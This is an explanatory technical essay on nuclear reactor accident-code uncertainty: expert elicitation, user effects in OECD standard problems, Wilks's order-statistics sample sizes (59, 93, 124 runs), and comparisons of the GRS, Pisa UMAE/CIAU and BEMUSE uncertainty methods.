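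The guidance has ten steps. The sponsor defines the problem, chooses the experts and plans the project. The experts then receive the same data, clarify the questions and practise. They give their judgements in workshops, where they must defend them, and the organisers combine and document the results. In the last step, which runs alongside all the others, independent reviewers follow the process so that they can object before the work is finished. Xing and Morrow also set out principles, including that experts speak for themselves and not for their employers, and disclose conflicts of interest.

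The expert elicitation guidance drew on three pilot studies that used a draft to obtain numbers for risk models. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a much smaller trial of an earlier version, on how to estimate the chance that reactor operators need more time for a task than they have. Four NRC specialists in human error and two industry specialists in risk assessment met online for two and a half hours, and two more people from industry answered by email. The experts shared their experience and advice but gave no numerical ratings. The project had no money for independent reviewers to follow the process.

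Coles, Baweja and Jefferson concluded that even a small project could gain the benefits of a structured process with little extra effort. The claim about effort is well supported, since the experts had only a few pages to read beforehand. The claim about benefits is less well supported, because there was no comparison group working without the structure and no later measurement to check the advice against. Four of the six people in the workshop came from the agency that paid for it, so the pilot also did little to test whether a panel can represent a whole technical community.

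### Scoring the experts

Roger Cooke's method, developed at Delft University of Technology, is the only remedy here that checks experts against facts. Besides the study's own questions, each expert answers test questions, called seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the expert does not. The expert gives a range for each answer, usually as three values: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one that the true value has a 5% chance of exceeding.

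The first score is calibration. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should see the true value fall below the range about once, above it about once, and in each half of the range about nine times. Suppose one expert's counts, from lowest to highest, are 2, 8, 8 and 2. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck about 62% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.62. A second expert, whose ranges are too narrow, gets 5, 5, 5 and 5. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly only about once in 7000 tries, so the score is about 0.0001.

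The second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert cannot do well by giving ranges wide enough to cover anything. In Cooke's standard version, an expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. Informativeness usually differs between experts by a factor of a few, while calibration can differ by a factor of thousands, as it does here, so a confident expert with poor calibration gets almost no weight. Goossens and Cooke reported more than 25 studies with the Delft methods, covering about 30,000 questions, with 4 to 20 experts in each study. Each study took between one month and one year of work.

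The method does not transfer directly to a PIRT. A rating of "high" has no range and no true value to compare it with, and Goossens and Cooke likewise criticised pairwise comparisons for giving no measure of uncertainty. Organisers would have to ask about quantities. For example, they might ask how many degrees the peak temperature in a coming integral test will change if emergency water arrives five seconds late, then score the answers after the test. Goossens and Cooke argued that any subject with real experts must have related experiments that could be used this way. For a reactor accident those experiments are small-scale, and an expert who predicts them well may still be wrong about a full-size plant, as the bypass tests showed.

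Xing and Morrow's NRC guidance leaves the question of how to weight experts for future work, along with more study of social biases. So for now, a sponsor has no official method for finding out which members of a PIRT panel deserve the most trust.

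## How much does the result depend on who runs the code?

After the experts have ranked the phenomena, an analyst describes the plant in an input deck, a file that lists the cells, pipes, pumps, starting conditions and choices of formula. Two competent engineers who write decks for the same plant and run the same code can get noticeably different predictions of the same accident.

Nuclear engineers call this dependence the user effect. The term seems to go back to D'Auria's *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions* (1990), written after teams using the same code version had repeatedly disagreed in international exercises. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines a user effect as any difference between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications for a given plant or test facility.

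### Predicting an experiment

Most of the evidence comes from the International Standard Problems, which the agency's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations has sponsored since the 1970s. A laboratory runs an experiment and describes the facility and the starting conditions. Teams from many countries calculate what happened, and the organisers compare their results with each other and with the measurements. The organisers withhold the measurements until the calculations are in if the problem is blind, and share them beforehand if it is open.

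In one IAEA exercise, teams calculated the same test three times, first from its planned conditions, then from its actual conditions, and finally after seeing the results. The second calculation is useful because a test rarely starts exactly as planned, and a team should not be penalized for that.

By 2000 the committee had sponsored more than 40 problems. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000), which summarises them, supports the claim that user effects were common and often large. But it describes the spread between teams in phrases such as "wide scatter" and gives no figures in degrees or seconds.

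In 1978, twelve institutions calculated the sudden emptying of a tall pressure vessel in Frankfurt, and some of them got different results from the same code. Engineers hoped that more advanced codes would solve the problem. In three later exercises, many teams used one of those codes, RELAP5/MOD2.

Engineers at LSTF, a Japanese test facility, simulated a small-break accident by opening a break with 5% of the cold leg's area and leaving the high-pressure injection pumps off. In such an accident, water in the U-shaped pipe before each coolant pump blocks the steam. The steam's pressure pushes down the water level in the core until the steam blows the pipe clear. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Integral Experiments Data, Databases, Benchmarks and Safety Joint Projects*, the core was uncovered from 120 to 155 seconds after the break.

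Eighteen institutions from 15 countries simulated the test, all with access to the results. They reproduced the sequence of events but not how far the water level fell or how hot the rods became. If the cladding heats up by 3 °C per second while dry, a timing error that leaves the core uncovered for 55 seconds instead of 35 makes the calculated cladding temperature 60 °C too high. Teams using the same version of RELAP5 got significantly different results because they made different decisions when writing their input decks.

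The Japanese hosts then ran extra calculations to explain the scatter. They traced it mainly to the formula for drag between steam and water at the joints between cells and at the break, combined with the way each team had laid out its cells. So the code had a weakness, and the size of its effect on the results depended on the user.

The French facility BETHSY copies a 900 MW power plant at 1:100 by volume. A test there combined a smaller, two-inch (5 cm) break with failed high-pressure injection and a late response by the operators. Twenty-five institutions from 19 countries submitted 28 blind and 20 open calculations. Some predicted the facility's overall behaviour well, and the teams as a group got all the important trends right. But the results again scattered widely among users of RELAP5/MOD2. Flow through the break was a problem even though the organisers had supplied the nozzle's characteristics.

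In June 1979 a steam generator tube ruptured at the Belgian nuclear plant Doel 2, and eight institutions later recalculated the event. The organisers gave them the plant data as an existing RELAP5 input deck, which should have removed most of the freedom that causes user effects. The teams' results agreed acceptably for the primary circuit. Their results for the steam generators varied widely because they had modified the deck. It was impossible to tell from the plant's records who was right about the details, because some records were 20 minutes out of sync with others.

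The experiments themselves probably explain little of the scatter, at least where laboratories have checked. Choi, Baek and colleagues (2011) reported in *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test* that the hosts of this more recent problem, on the Korean facility ATLAS, repeated a test from the year before and found excellent agreement between the two.

### Does seeing the answer help?

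The table shows how many teams or calculations took part in the blind and open stages of five problems.

| Problem | Experiment | Blind | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-13 | Large break, LOFT | 8 calculations | 4 calculations |
| ISP-22 | Loss of feedwater, SPES (Italy) | 17 institutions | 4 submissions |
| ISP-25 | Reflood with nitrogen, ACHILLES (UK) | 7 institutions | 3 institutions |
| ISP-27 | Small break, BETHSY | 28 calculations | 20 calculations |
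| ISP-50 | Break in an injection line, ATLAS | 17 calculations | 16 calculations |

The open calculations were better in some of these. At ACHILLES, nitrogen followed the last of the accumulator water and pushed a surge of water into a bundle of 69 heated rods. The blind predictions varied widely, even between similar versions of the same code. The open ones were better, mostly because the teams found better ways to represent the nitrogen. The open calculations for BETHSY were also generally better.

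The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (1983) reported that the teams making blind calculations of the LOFT test predicted the heating of the cladding adequately but did less well on when it would quench. The open submissions had similar faults. In another exercise, on a burst water line in a model containment building, the open results were about as far off as the blind results from an earlier national exercise on the same experiment. Engineers later reused the LOFT test to compare uncertainty methods.

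Comparisons between blind and open stages are never quite fair, because the teams change. Only three of the seven institutions in the ACHILLES exercise returned for the open round, and teams that return may be the most capable or have the most to correct. Two organisations joined the ATLAS exercise only after the blind stage, and one code dropped out.

An open calculation can also match the measurements better for the wrong reasons. A system code has many adjustable factors, and a team that knows the measured results can change them until the curves agree. The 1998 report on good practice warned that unrealistic values can give the right answer because errors cancel. This is close to Lewis's complaint about "maturing" a code, except that here the user does the adjusting. The blind result is the relevant one for licensing, because nobody will have measurements from the accident to adjust to.

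A blind prediction can match the data by luck. D'Auria's *OECD CSNI ISP 18* describes a prediction that the University of Pisa made for a small break at LOBI using RELAP4, an older code that assumes water and steam are always at the same temperature. The prediction came so close to the data that people asked whether the team had known the results in advance. But twenty-five institutions entered the exercise, and if each had a 5% chance of a close match by luck, the chance that at least one would get it was about 72%.

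### Where the differences come from

Nodalization gives the user the most freedom. Most codes treat a plant as a network of one-dimensional pipes, so the user must decide how to represent a three-dimensional vessel with them. One user may model the downcomer as a single pipe, where falling water meets all the rising steam. Another may split it into parallel channels, so that water can fall on one side while steam rises on the other. In a 1977 LOFT exercise, splitting the downcomer this way let more emergency water through in the calculation. *Interaction of User and Models on System Code Predictions* examined such choices in a natural-circulation test at LOBI, but its six teams used five different codes, so the effect of the user is hard to separate from that of the code.

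Users also choose among formulas and set factors that the code leaves open. The most familiar of these factors is the discharge coefficient of the break. In one LOFT exercise, the teams applied various multipliers of this kind. At ACHILLES, the assumed resistance to flow through the pipes was decisive.

Users also make mistakes with starting and boundary conditions. Some simulate the pipe break before the simulated plant has settled into a steady state. In a Swedish test, initial conditions that teams had entered incorrectly caused part of the gap between prediction and measurement.

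Sometimes the error comes from the information about the facility. For the Italian test at SPES, the organisers had not adequately specified the heat losses before the teams began. In the 1977 LOFT test, the flow readings at the break added up to about 1.39 times the water the system had held at the start, so the organisers multiplied them all by 0.72. A break model tuned to the raw readings would have emptied the simulated reactor much too fast.

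The time step matters most in codes that calculate each new state entirely from the previous one. Suppose the cladding is 400 °C hotter than the steam and the difference shrinks at a rate of one-tenth its current value per second. After 10 seconds the exact difference is 147 °C. A calculation with one-second steps gives about 139 °C, and one with five-second steps gives 100 °C. Real codes use much shorter steps and usually limit them automatically, but users can override the setting. The time step also has to suit the nodalization. In many codes, fluid must not cross more than one cell in a step, so steam moving at 50 m/s through one-metre cells allows steps of at most 0.02 seconds, and halving the cell length halves that limit.

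Even the computer and the compiler, the program that translates the code into machine instructions, have a non-negligible effect on the result. Different machines may round numbers differently, and a system code has many thresholds, such as the temperature below which water can wet the cladding. A tiny rounding difference can make a cell cross a threshold one time step earlier, after which the two calculations diverge. This fits the agency's definition of a user effect, even though the user has done nothing differently.

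Aksan, D'Auria and Städtke (1993) argued in *User Effects on the Thermal-Hydraulic Transient System Code Calculations* that some differences called "user effects" have other causes. The cause affects the remedy, since training will not help a team that received the wrong heat losses, and a better description of the facility will not help a team that does not understand its code.

### Do the remedies work?

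The 1998 report drew on a questionnaire to regulators, vendors and research centres in eight countries, and made 15 recommendations. The main remedies were:

- **Guidelines and training.** Users should have detailed advice on how to draw cells and choose options, and should practise on experiments before they analyse a plant.
- **A frozen method.** An organisation freezes the written rules for using the code as well as the code itself. The rules include the nodalization, which its analysts should have checked against tests.
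- **Independent review.** A second engineer checks the deck and traces each number to a drawing or other source.
- **Automated input.** A program called a pre-processor helps to build the deck and checks it for inconsistent heights, areas and masses.

The report said that training and these programs had been "found effective" but gave no data. The best evidence on experience comes from two problems on a large German containment building, one with 15 institutions and the other with 10. In both, the quality of the teams' predictions was related to their earlier experience with similar tasks. Experienced teams may also have had more staff, time or money, so this does not prove that training was the cause.

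D'Auria and others have run courses for code users. *The 'Code-User Effect' and the International Training Program* (D'Auria, 2007) describes one at Texas A&M University, which had 26 participants from 12 countries and about 30 scientists to organise and teach it. Participants who solved the assigned problems received a certificate. The examination tested whether they could use the code, but not whether their later predictions would differ less from one another. An organiser could test that by giving trained and untrained analysts the same code and the same blind problem.

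Independent review is easier to justify. After the Swedish test, teams improved their results partly by correcting mistakes in their input, which another engineer could have found without seeing any measurements. Review is less likely to catch a defensible but unlucky choice of cells.

Shared decks and common rules reduce differences more directly. Doel 2 showed that sharing a deck is not enough if people then change it. In the later comparison of uncertainty methods, participants agreed in June 2007 on common nodalization requirements for the full-size plant calculation, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase IV Report* (2008). This should narrow the spread of results, but it won't necessarily make them more accurate. If the agreed cells distort the flow in the downcomer, every team will make the same error, and the narrow spread will make the results look more accurate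 than they are.

### Is the user inside the uncertainty band?

In 1993 Aksan wrote that none of the methods for judging the accuracy and uncertainty of codes had dealt directly with the user's influence. Five years later the agency's report on good practice mentioned methods proposed to account for this influence and other factors.

The CSAU demonstration made no correction for the effect of the user, and the group never varied the cells in its model of the plant. Using the same cells for the tests and the plant captured the errors of those cells, but the result does not show what temperature another competent team would have calculated with TRAC.

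The same is true of any method that builds one deck and varies only its numerical inputs. A method based on errors in past predictions can include some user effect if many teams made those predictions.

If the user's contribution to the uncertainty is independent of the other sources, an analyst can combine their standard deviations by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. If the user and the other sources each had a standard deviation of 100 °F, including the user would raise the 95th percentile by about 68 °F. The user's 100 °F is invented because the published summaries do not give a real figure.

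Differences between users could arguably be left out of the uncertainty estimate. A regulator licenses one organisation's calculation, made by trained staff under a fixed procedure. Universities and newcomers take part in the standard problems alongside vendors, so the scatter in the results probably overstates the differences between professional teams, and a careful vendor should not be penalised for other people's mistakes. But this assumes that the regulator can tell who is careful, and the standard problems have repeatedly surprised teams that thought they understood their code. A fixed procedure also makes an organisation's analysts agree, but their agreement doesn't show that the procedure is right.

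A regulator can test this dependence for a particular plant by having its own staff write a second input deck without looking at the vendor's. If the two peak temperatures are 200 °F apart, the vendor's uncertainty band is probably too narrow or one of the decks contains an error. Agreement is weaker evidence that the band and the decks are sound, particularly when both teams learned from the same manual.

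## Why do many analyses use 59 or 124 computer runs?

The CSAU group used 184 TRAC runs and a fitted formula, called a response surface, to estimate a 95th percentile. An analyst who only needs an upper bound on that percentile can use 59 runs and no fitted formula. Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, traces this idea to Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control, who wanted to infer from a sample the range that would contain most of a factory's output. The mathematician Samuel Wilks solved the problem in 1941 using only the rank order of the sampled values.

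### Wilks's theorem

Suppose an analyst feeds a code with randomly chosen inputs, and let Q be the true 95th percentile of the peak temperatures it would produce. Nobody knows Q or the shape of the distribution. By definition, though, each run has a 95% chance of falling below Q. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fall below Q is 0.95^n. Only then is the largest result too low to serve as a bound, so the largest result bounds Q with probability

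1 − 0.95^n

The chance that the largest result exceeds Q is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59, so 59 is the smallest number that gives 95% confidence. In a 95/95 statement, the first figure is the share of outcomes below the bound, and the second is how often the procedure works. If many analysts each made 59 runs, about 95 in 100 would get a largest result above Q.

With more runs, the analyst can discard the most extreme results. The second-largest result is too low if no run, or exactly one, lands above Q. The chance of that is

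0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1)

which first drops below 5% at n = 93. Adding a third term, for exactly two runs above Q, gives the third-largest of 124.

None of these formulas includes the number of uncertain inputs. Each run draws a new value for every input and produces one temperature, and the derivation uses only whether that temperature is above or below Q. Similarly, a poll's margin of error depends on how many people answered, not on how many things influenced their votes. A response surface, by contrast, needs more runs for each added parameter. An analyst using Wilks's theorem can therefore keep phenomena that the experts ranked as only moderately important, although someone still has to find a range for each one.

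The theorem holds for any continuous distribution but requires a simple random sample. Mendizábal Sanz, of Spain's nuclear regulator, warns against combining it with Latin hypercube sampling, a popular technique that divides each input's range into equally likely slices and draws once from each. This technique covers the range more evenly, but the runs are no longer independent.

### The GRS method

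GRS began applying the theorem to reactor codes in about 1990. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes the steps. The analyst lists the sources of uncertainty and gives each a range, a probability distribution and, where necessary, a link to other inputs. A computer then draws random sets of values, and the analyst runs the code once for each set. With 59 runs, the largest calculated temperature is the 95/95 bound. With 100 runs, the bound is the second-largest temperature, because using the second-largest requires at least 93 runs and using the third-largest requires at least 124.

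Porter's *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, realistic methods moved towards it after Guba, Makai and Pál published a general framework in 2003. Westinghouse, for example, replaced its response surfaces with a method that uses 124 runs.

German engineers have also used the formula with a lower percentage. Their standard analysis follows one "penalised" hot rod, with its power set at the accident limit, but they disagreed about whether this rod gets the hottest. The commission that advises the German government on reactor safety suggested treating all 2000 to 3000 high-power rods statistically. Showing with 95/95 confidence that none of them exceeds 1200 °C would take 59 runs, each covering all of these rods, which Kloos and Pointner considered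 impracticable. The commission therefore formulated a weaker criterion that lets one rod exceed 1200 °C.

Kloos and Pointner showed that if there is at least a 70% chance that no rod exceeds the limit, there is at least a 95% chance that no more than one does. Since 0.7^9 is about 0.04, nine runs without an exceedance are enough to establish the 70% chance with 95% confidence. But the 95% chance that no more than one rod exceeds the limit assumes that rods overheat independently. An uncertain input that all rods share, such as a heat-transfer coefficient, could heat many of them together. A 30% chance that some rod exceeds the limit might then be nearly a 30% chance that many do, so nine runs would be much weaker evidence of safety.

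### What a small sample costs

The largest of 59 results is usually well above the 95th percentile, which it is meant to bound, and lies on average at about the 98th percentile of the code's results. If the temperatures are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 200 °F, the largest of 59 is on average about 130 °F above the true 95th percentile, while the third-largest of 124 is only about 80 °F above it. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, also warned that 59 runs tend to give a substantial overestimate.

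A safe plant can also fail the test. Suppose the true chance of exceeding the limit is 1%, well within the 5% that a 95/95 criterion allows. The chance that all 59 runs stay below the limit is 0.99^59, or 55%, so there is a 45% chance that at least one run exceeds it. More runs reduce this risk:

| Runs | Result used as the bound | Confidence | Chance that this plant fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | largest | 95.1% | 45% |
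| 93 | second-largest | 95.0% | 24% |
| 124 | third-largest | 95.0% | 13% |

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, tested an imaginary device with 2500 possible states, 25 of them unsafe. They found no violation in 55 of 100 sets of 59 runs, and described this as falsely concluding that the device was safe. But the device is acceptable by a 95% criterion, since only 1% of its states are unsafe, so the 45 sets that did find a violation were false alarms. Their example supports a stricter criterion. With 458 runs, enough for a claim about 99% of outcomes with 99% confidence, only one set in 100 missed the unsafe states.

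The analyst must also choose the number of runs in advance. Kloos and Pointner describe increasing the number if a run exceeds the limit. Suppose an analyst makes 59 runs, finds that one exceeds the limit, adds 34 more and then uses the second-largest result of all 93. A plant with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit can then pass at either 59 or 93 runs, so its chance of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. The real confidence is then 92.5%, although each calculation looks correct by itself.

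### Different samples, different bounds

Repeating the exercise with new random inputs gives a different bound, and half the time the new bound is higher. Pál and Makai (2005) illustrated this in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* with four samples of 100 values from the same distribution. The largest values were 33, 38, 36 and 53. If the limit were 40 and four analysts each used the largest value from one sample as the bound, three would have passed and the fourth would have failed.

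In 2013 they drew 1000 samples of 59 from that distribution, whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value in each sample was above the true percentile in about 940 samples, close to the 952 expected from the theorem. But those largest values ranged from 22 to 132, so the size of the margin that an analyst reports to a regulator depends partly on chance.

Lee, of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, reported the same problem with a real accident code, using 3500 calculations. The bound from 59 runs fluctuated by as much as the uncertainty it was supposed to measure, and Lee recommended more than 93 runs. The 3500 calculations took two weeks on a cluster of 14 personal computers, so computing time is no longer a strong reason to stop at 59.

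Pál and Makai proposed a sign test, in which the analyst counts how many runs stay below the limit instead of using the largest value. With 100 runs, at least 99 must stay below. This is the same as requiring the second-largest of the 100 values to be below the limit, so a plant passes or fails on the same samples as under the GRS method. The analyst no longer reports a temperature that changes from sample to sample, but the pass-or-fail result can still change.

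An owner whose plant fails may be tempted to try again with a new seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" inputs. The plant with a 1% chance of exceeding the limit has a 55% chance of passing with one seed and a 91% chance of passing at least once with three, so its owner might see the extra tries as correcting bad luck. But a plant with a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, which should pass less than 5% of the time, has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

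Mendizábal Sanz writes that trying another sample after a failure invalidates the analysis. He says regulators should control how the sample is generated, by imposing the seed or checking that an automatic process outside the analyst's control chose it. Adding one unimportant input can still produce a new sample from the same seed, because it can change which random numbers go to which inputs. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to finalize the list of inputs before the first run.

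### Three limits at once

Mendizábal Sanz points out that it is unclear whether the "high level of probability" in the US rule applies separately to the limits on temperature, local oxidation and hydrogen or to all of them together. Suppose each limit has a 4% chance of being exceeded. Each would pass a 95% test on its own, but the chance of exceeding at least one could range from 4%, if the exceedances always coincide, to 12%, if they never do.

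Guba, Makai and Pál favoured a joint test. Pál and Makai later gave an example with two correlated outputs and 100 runs, in which each output broke its limit once, in different runs. With 95% confidence, each output stayed within its own limit at least 95.3% of the time, but the lower bound for both staying within their limits at once was 93.8%. The device therefore passed two separate tests but failed the joint one.

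To bound several outputs jointly, analysts use an extension of Wilks's theorem that Abraham Wald published in 1943. The analyst takes the highest temperature as the first bound and removes that run from the sample. The highest oxidation among the remaining runs is the second bound. The analyst then removes that run too and takes the highest remaining hydrogen figure as the third. Each additional output uses up one more run from the top of the sample, just as moving from the largest result to the second-largest does for a single output, so one, two and three outputs again require 59, 93 and 124 runs.

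With these 124 runs, the temperature bound is again the largest result, so a plant with a 1% chance of exceeding the temperature limit would fail the test 71% of the time. This use of 124 runs therefore lacks the advantage shown in the table above.

Nutt and Wallis (2004), in *Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes*, read the regulations as setting a separate criterion for each output, with the 95% applying to each output's own distribution. They used a "bracketing" approach to work out the confidence. If three outputs rise and fall together perfectly, 59 runs give 95% confidence that the largest result for each output bounds that output's 95th percentile. In the worst case, the three chances of failure, each 0.95^n, add up, and their total drops below 5% at n = 80. On this reading, 80 runs are always enough for three outputs. Orechwa (2005) continued the exchange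 in *Comments on 'Evaluation of nuclear safety from the outputs of computer codes'*.

Mendizábal Sanz considers the joint test the safer choice for a regulator, because a plant that passes it also passes each separate test. He also shows that a joint test can be done with 59 runs instead of 124. The analyst divides each output by its limit and keeps only the largest of the three ratios from each run. Wilks's original theorem then applies, because each run gives a single number. If the largest ratio is below 1 in all 59 runs, the plant meets all three limits jointly at 95/95.

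| What the analyst shows for three outputs | Runs |
|---|---|
| Each output's own 95th percentile is bounded, with 95% confidence in all three bounds | 59 to 80 |
| All three limits hold together, using one ratio per run | 59 |
| All three limits hold together, with a separate bound for each output | 124 |
| All three limits hold together, but each output comes from separate calculations | 244 for each output |

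So the dispute over 59 or 124 runs affects passing or failing less than one would expect from the difference in run count. The extra runs mainly give tighter bounds on the individual outputs. The dispute also matters less in a large break, because hot cladding causes both the oxidation and the hydrogen, so temperature, oxidation and hydrogen tend to rise together.

### What a 95/95 claim leaves out

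The 95% confidence covers only the error from making a limited number of runs. It assumes that the input distributions are right, but Mendizábal Sanz notes that analysts have traditionally set these by expert judgement, which can be quite subjective. Suppose correct input ranges would give temperatures with a standard deviation of 200 °F, but the analyst's ranges are too narrow and give 130 °F around the same mean. If both distributions are normal, the chance that the largest of 59 results exceeds the true 95th percentile is about 29%, not 95%. For the third-largest of 124 it is under 4%. The chance falls with more runs because the bound gets closer to the 95th percentile of the analyst's distribution, which is too low. The 59-run bound tends to exceed that percentile by more, which gives some accidental protection.

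Sampling also misses errors that all the runs share. An analyst can treat a doubtful formula as uncertain by multiplying its result by a random factor, but a phenomenon that the code leaves out has no formula to multiply. The CSAU group would therefore have needed its separate corrections after 59 runs just as it did after 184, and a different user's input deck could still shift all 59 results. If the code crashes more often in severe cases and the analyst discards those runs, the remaining runs are no longer a random sample and their largest result may be too low.

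Mendizábal Sanz argues that 95/95 can still be enough because it is not the only protection. Regulators choose severe accidents and set limits well below the point of damage, and even realistic methods contain some pessimistic assumptions. For example, analysts look for the worst break size and do the uncertainty analysis there, instead of sampling the size. These margins may well be larger than the errors that sampling misses, but a 95/95 calculation cannot show that they are.

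## Do different uncertainty methods give the same answer?

A 95/95 bound depends on the input ranges analysts choose, and two teams rarely choose the same ones. Partly for this reason, a group at the University of Pisa developed methods that need no input ranges. In these methods, the analyst measures a code's error on past experiments and assumes the error will be about the same for a power plant.

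The methods fall into two families. One propagates errors in the inputs through the code, and includes CSAU, the GRS method and nearly every method the industry uses. The other extrapolates errors in the code's output. Petruzzi and D'Auria (2010), of the Pisa group, argue against the first family in *Uncertainties in Predictions by Thermal-Hydraulic Codes*. An input deck can contain about 100,000 numbers, and analysts use expert judgement to choose at most several dozen of them to vary.

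### From past errors to a plant

The Pisa group's first method is the Uncertainty Methodology based on Accuracy Extrapolation (UMAE). The analyst works through five steps:

1. Collect integral tests of the accident in question from facilities of different sizes.
2. Write an input deck for each facility, run the code and compare the calculated curves with the measured ones. A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into slow and fast fluctuations, turns the differences into a score. If the score is poor, revise the cells and try again.
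3. Check that the code's errors do not change as the facilities get larger.
4. Write the plant's deck by the same rules, and check that the calculated accident goes through the same phenomena as the tests.
5. Run the plant calculation once and attach the spread of past errors to it.

Suppose the measured peak in every facility was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the calculated peak. If the code gives 1200 K for the plant, the uncertainty band runs from 1080 to 1320 K. The band also includes part of the user effect.

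The second method, Code with the capability of Internal Assessment of Uncertainty (CIAU), stores these errors in a table so analysts don't have to collect them again for each accident. Six quantities describe the state of the plant: the pressure above the core, the mass of water in the main circuit, the steam generators' pressure and water level, the cladding temperature and the core's power. The developers divided each quantity into three to nine intervals, giving 8100 combinations. The table holds the typical error in the calculated quantities for each combination, and a separate list holds errors in timing. As the code steps through an accident, it looks up the errors for the current state and uses them to draw a band around its calculated curve.

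A combination can contain errors from any kind of accident. This is efficient, but it assumes that a code's error depends on the plant's present state and not on how the plant got there. Petruzzi and D'Auria acknowledged that there is no fundamental principle for combining errors from different facilities and accidents, so the procedure needs detailed validation.

### Does the error depend on size?

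Both Pisa methods make the stronger assumption that a code's accuracy is a statistical quantity that does not depend on scale, so the errors measured in small facilities also apply to the plant. *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU Methodology* (Kovtonyuk, Petruzzi and D'Auria, 2011) states this assumption explicitly.

TRAC's treatment of emergency-water bypass is a counterexample, because its error at full scale was much larger than at the two smallest scales and in the opposite direction. An analyst with data from only the two small facilities would have seen no clear trend in step 3 and continued with the method. But peak temperature depends on many phenomena besides bypass, so its error may vary less with size. The OECD's evidence that code accuracy may not depend on test size supports the Pisa group, although no integral facility is close to full size. Extrapolating from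 small tests is also a problem for the first family, since analysts often take input ranges from such tests.

Glaeser (2010), in *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment*, described another objection to methods based on output errors. When the vendor Siemens asked the NRC to license one, the NRC was concerned about compensating errors and asked Siemens to propagate uncertainties from the inputs instead. A code that overpredicts both the heat released from the fuel and the cooling can match a test almost perfectly, but the two errors may not cancel in a plant, where the proportions differ. Glaeser, who worked at GRS, added that the result depends on which integral experiments the analyst selects.

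By 2010, according to Glaeser, seven countries had used realistic calculations with an uncertainty evaluation in licensing, but only Brazil and Argentina had used CIAU. One practical reason is that only the Pisa group had the table of errors, and it covered only the codes RELAP5 and CATHARE.

### Five methods on one small break

The OECD's Uncertainty Methods Study, published in 1998, was the first large comparison. Five groups calculated the 5% cold-leg break at the Japanese facility LSTF that had already served as a standard problem. GRS, the French institute IPSN and the Spanish fuel company ENUSA sampled inputs from probability distributions. AEA Technology in Britain gave each input a range without probabilities and looked for bounds on the results. The University of Pisa used UMAE.

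The five groups got different bands. Aksan (2000), in *Best Estimate Methods in Thermal Hydraulic Safety Analysis*, summarised a 1998 seminar in Ankara that attributed the differences mainly to how conservatively each group had set its input ranges. Most of the ranges were pessimistic. A band made wide on purpose will usually contain the measurement, so finding the measurement inside it is only weak evidence that the method gets the width right.

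After the study closed, the Pisa group ran one input deck on several versions of RELAP5. According to D'Auria, in *The Findings from the OECD/NEA/CSNI UMS (Uncertainty Method Study)*, the version that two of the participants had used gave a peak temperature 170 K higher than the others. This difference between code versions, which is unrelated to statistics, could explain some of the disagreement between the groups' upper limits. It also supports the CSAU group's decision to freeze one version of the code.

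### Ten teams and a known answer

The larger comparison was BEMUSE (Best Estimate Methods – Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation), which the OECD ran from January 2004 to September 2010. *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation* (Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues, 2011) lists 14 participating teams from 12 organisations in ten countries, using six codes. All the teams sampled inputs except those from Pisa, which used CIAU.

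The first half concerned LOFT test L2-5, a double-ended break of a cold leg. The teams first recalculated the test, whose results had long been public. De Crécy, Bazin and colleagues coordinated the next phase, reported in *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007), in which the teams put uncertainty bands around their calculations. Each band ran from a lower limit for the 5th percentile to an upper limit for the 95th, both with 95% confidence. Each team chose which inputs to treat as uncertain. The table covers the ten teams whose bands Glaeser and colleagues published.

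| Quantity | Narrowest band | Widest band | Bands that missed the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First temperature peak | 138 K | 471 K | 1 of 10 |
| Second temperature peak | 127 K | 599 K | 1 of 10 |
| Start of accumulator injection | 0.7 s | 15.5 s | 4 of 10 |
| Complete quenching of the core | 10 s | more than 78 s | 0 of 10 |

Six of the 40 bands missed the measured value. If the input ranges had been right, each band would have had about a 3% chance of missing, so one or two misses would have been normal. The six misses are weaker evidence against the input ranges than the count suggests, because four of them concern the same event in the same test. All the bands for quenching contained the measured value, but three teams' bands had no real upper limit because their calculations ended or crashed before the core had quenched.

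The Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) missed the first peak because its whole band was too high. The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland missed the second because its upper limit was too low, which is the dangerous direction. Each had a narrow band around a fairly inaccurate central calculation.

The upper limits, which a regulator would compare with the legal limit, differed by up to 150 K for the first peak and 200 K for the second. Chance accounts for some of this. Petruzzi and D'Auria reported that in the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute's 3500 runs of this test, the upper limit for the first peak varied by about 200 K between samples of 59 runs and by about 120 K between samples of 93. If ten teams used the same code and the same input ranges, their highest and lowest upper limits would therefore typically differ by 90 to 130 K by chance alone.

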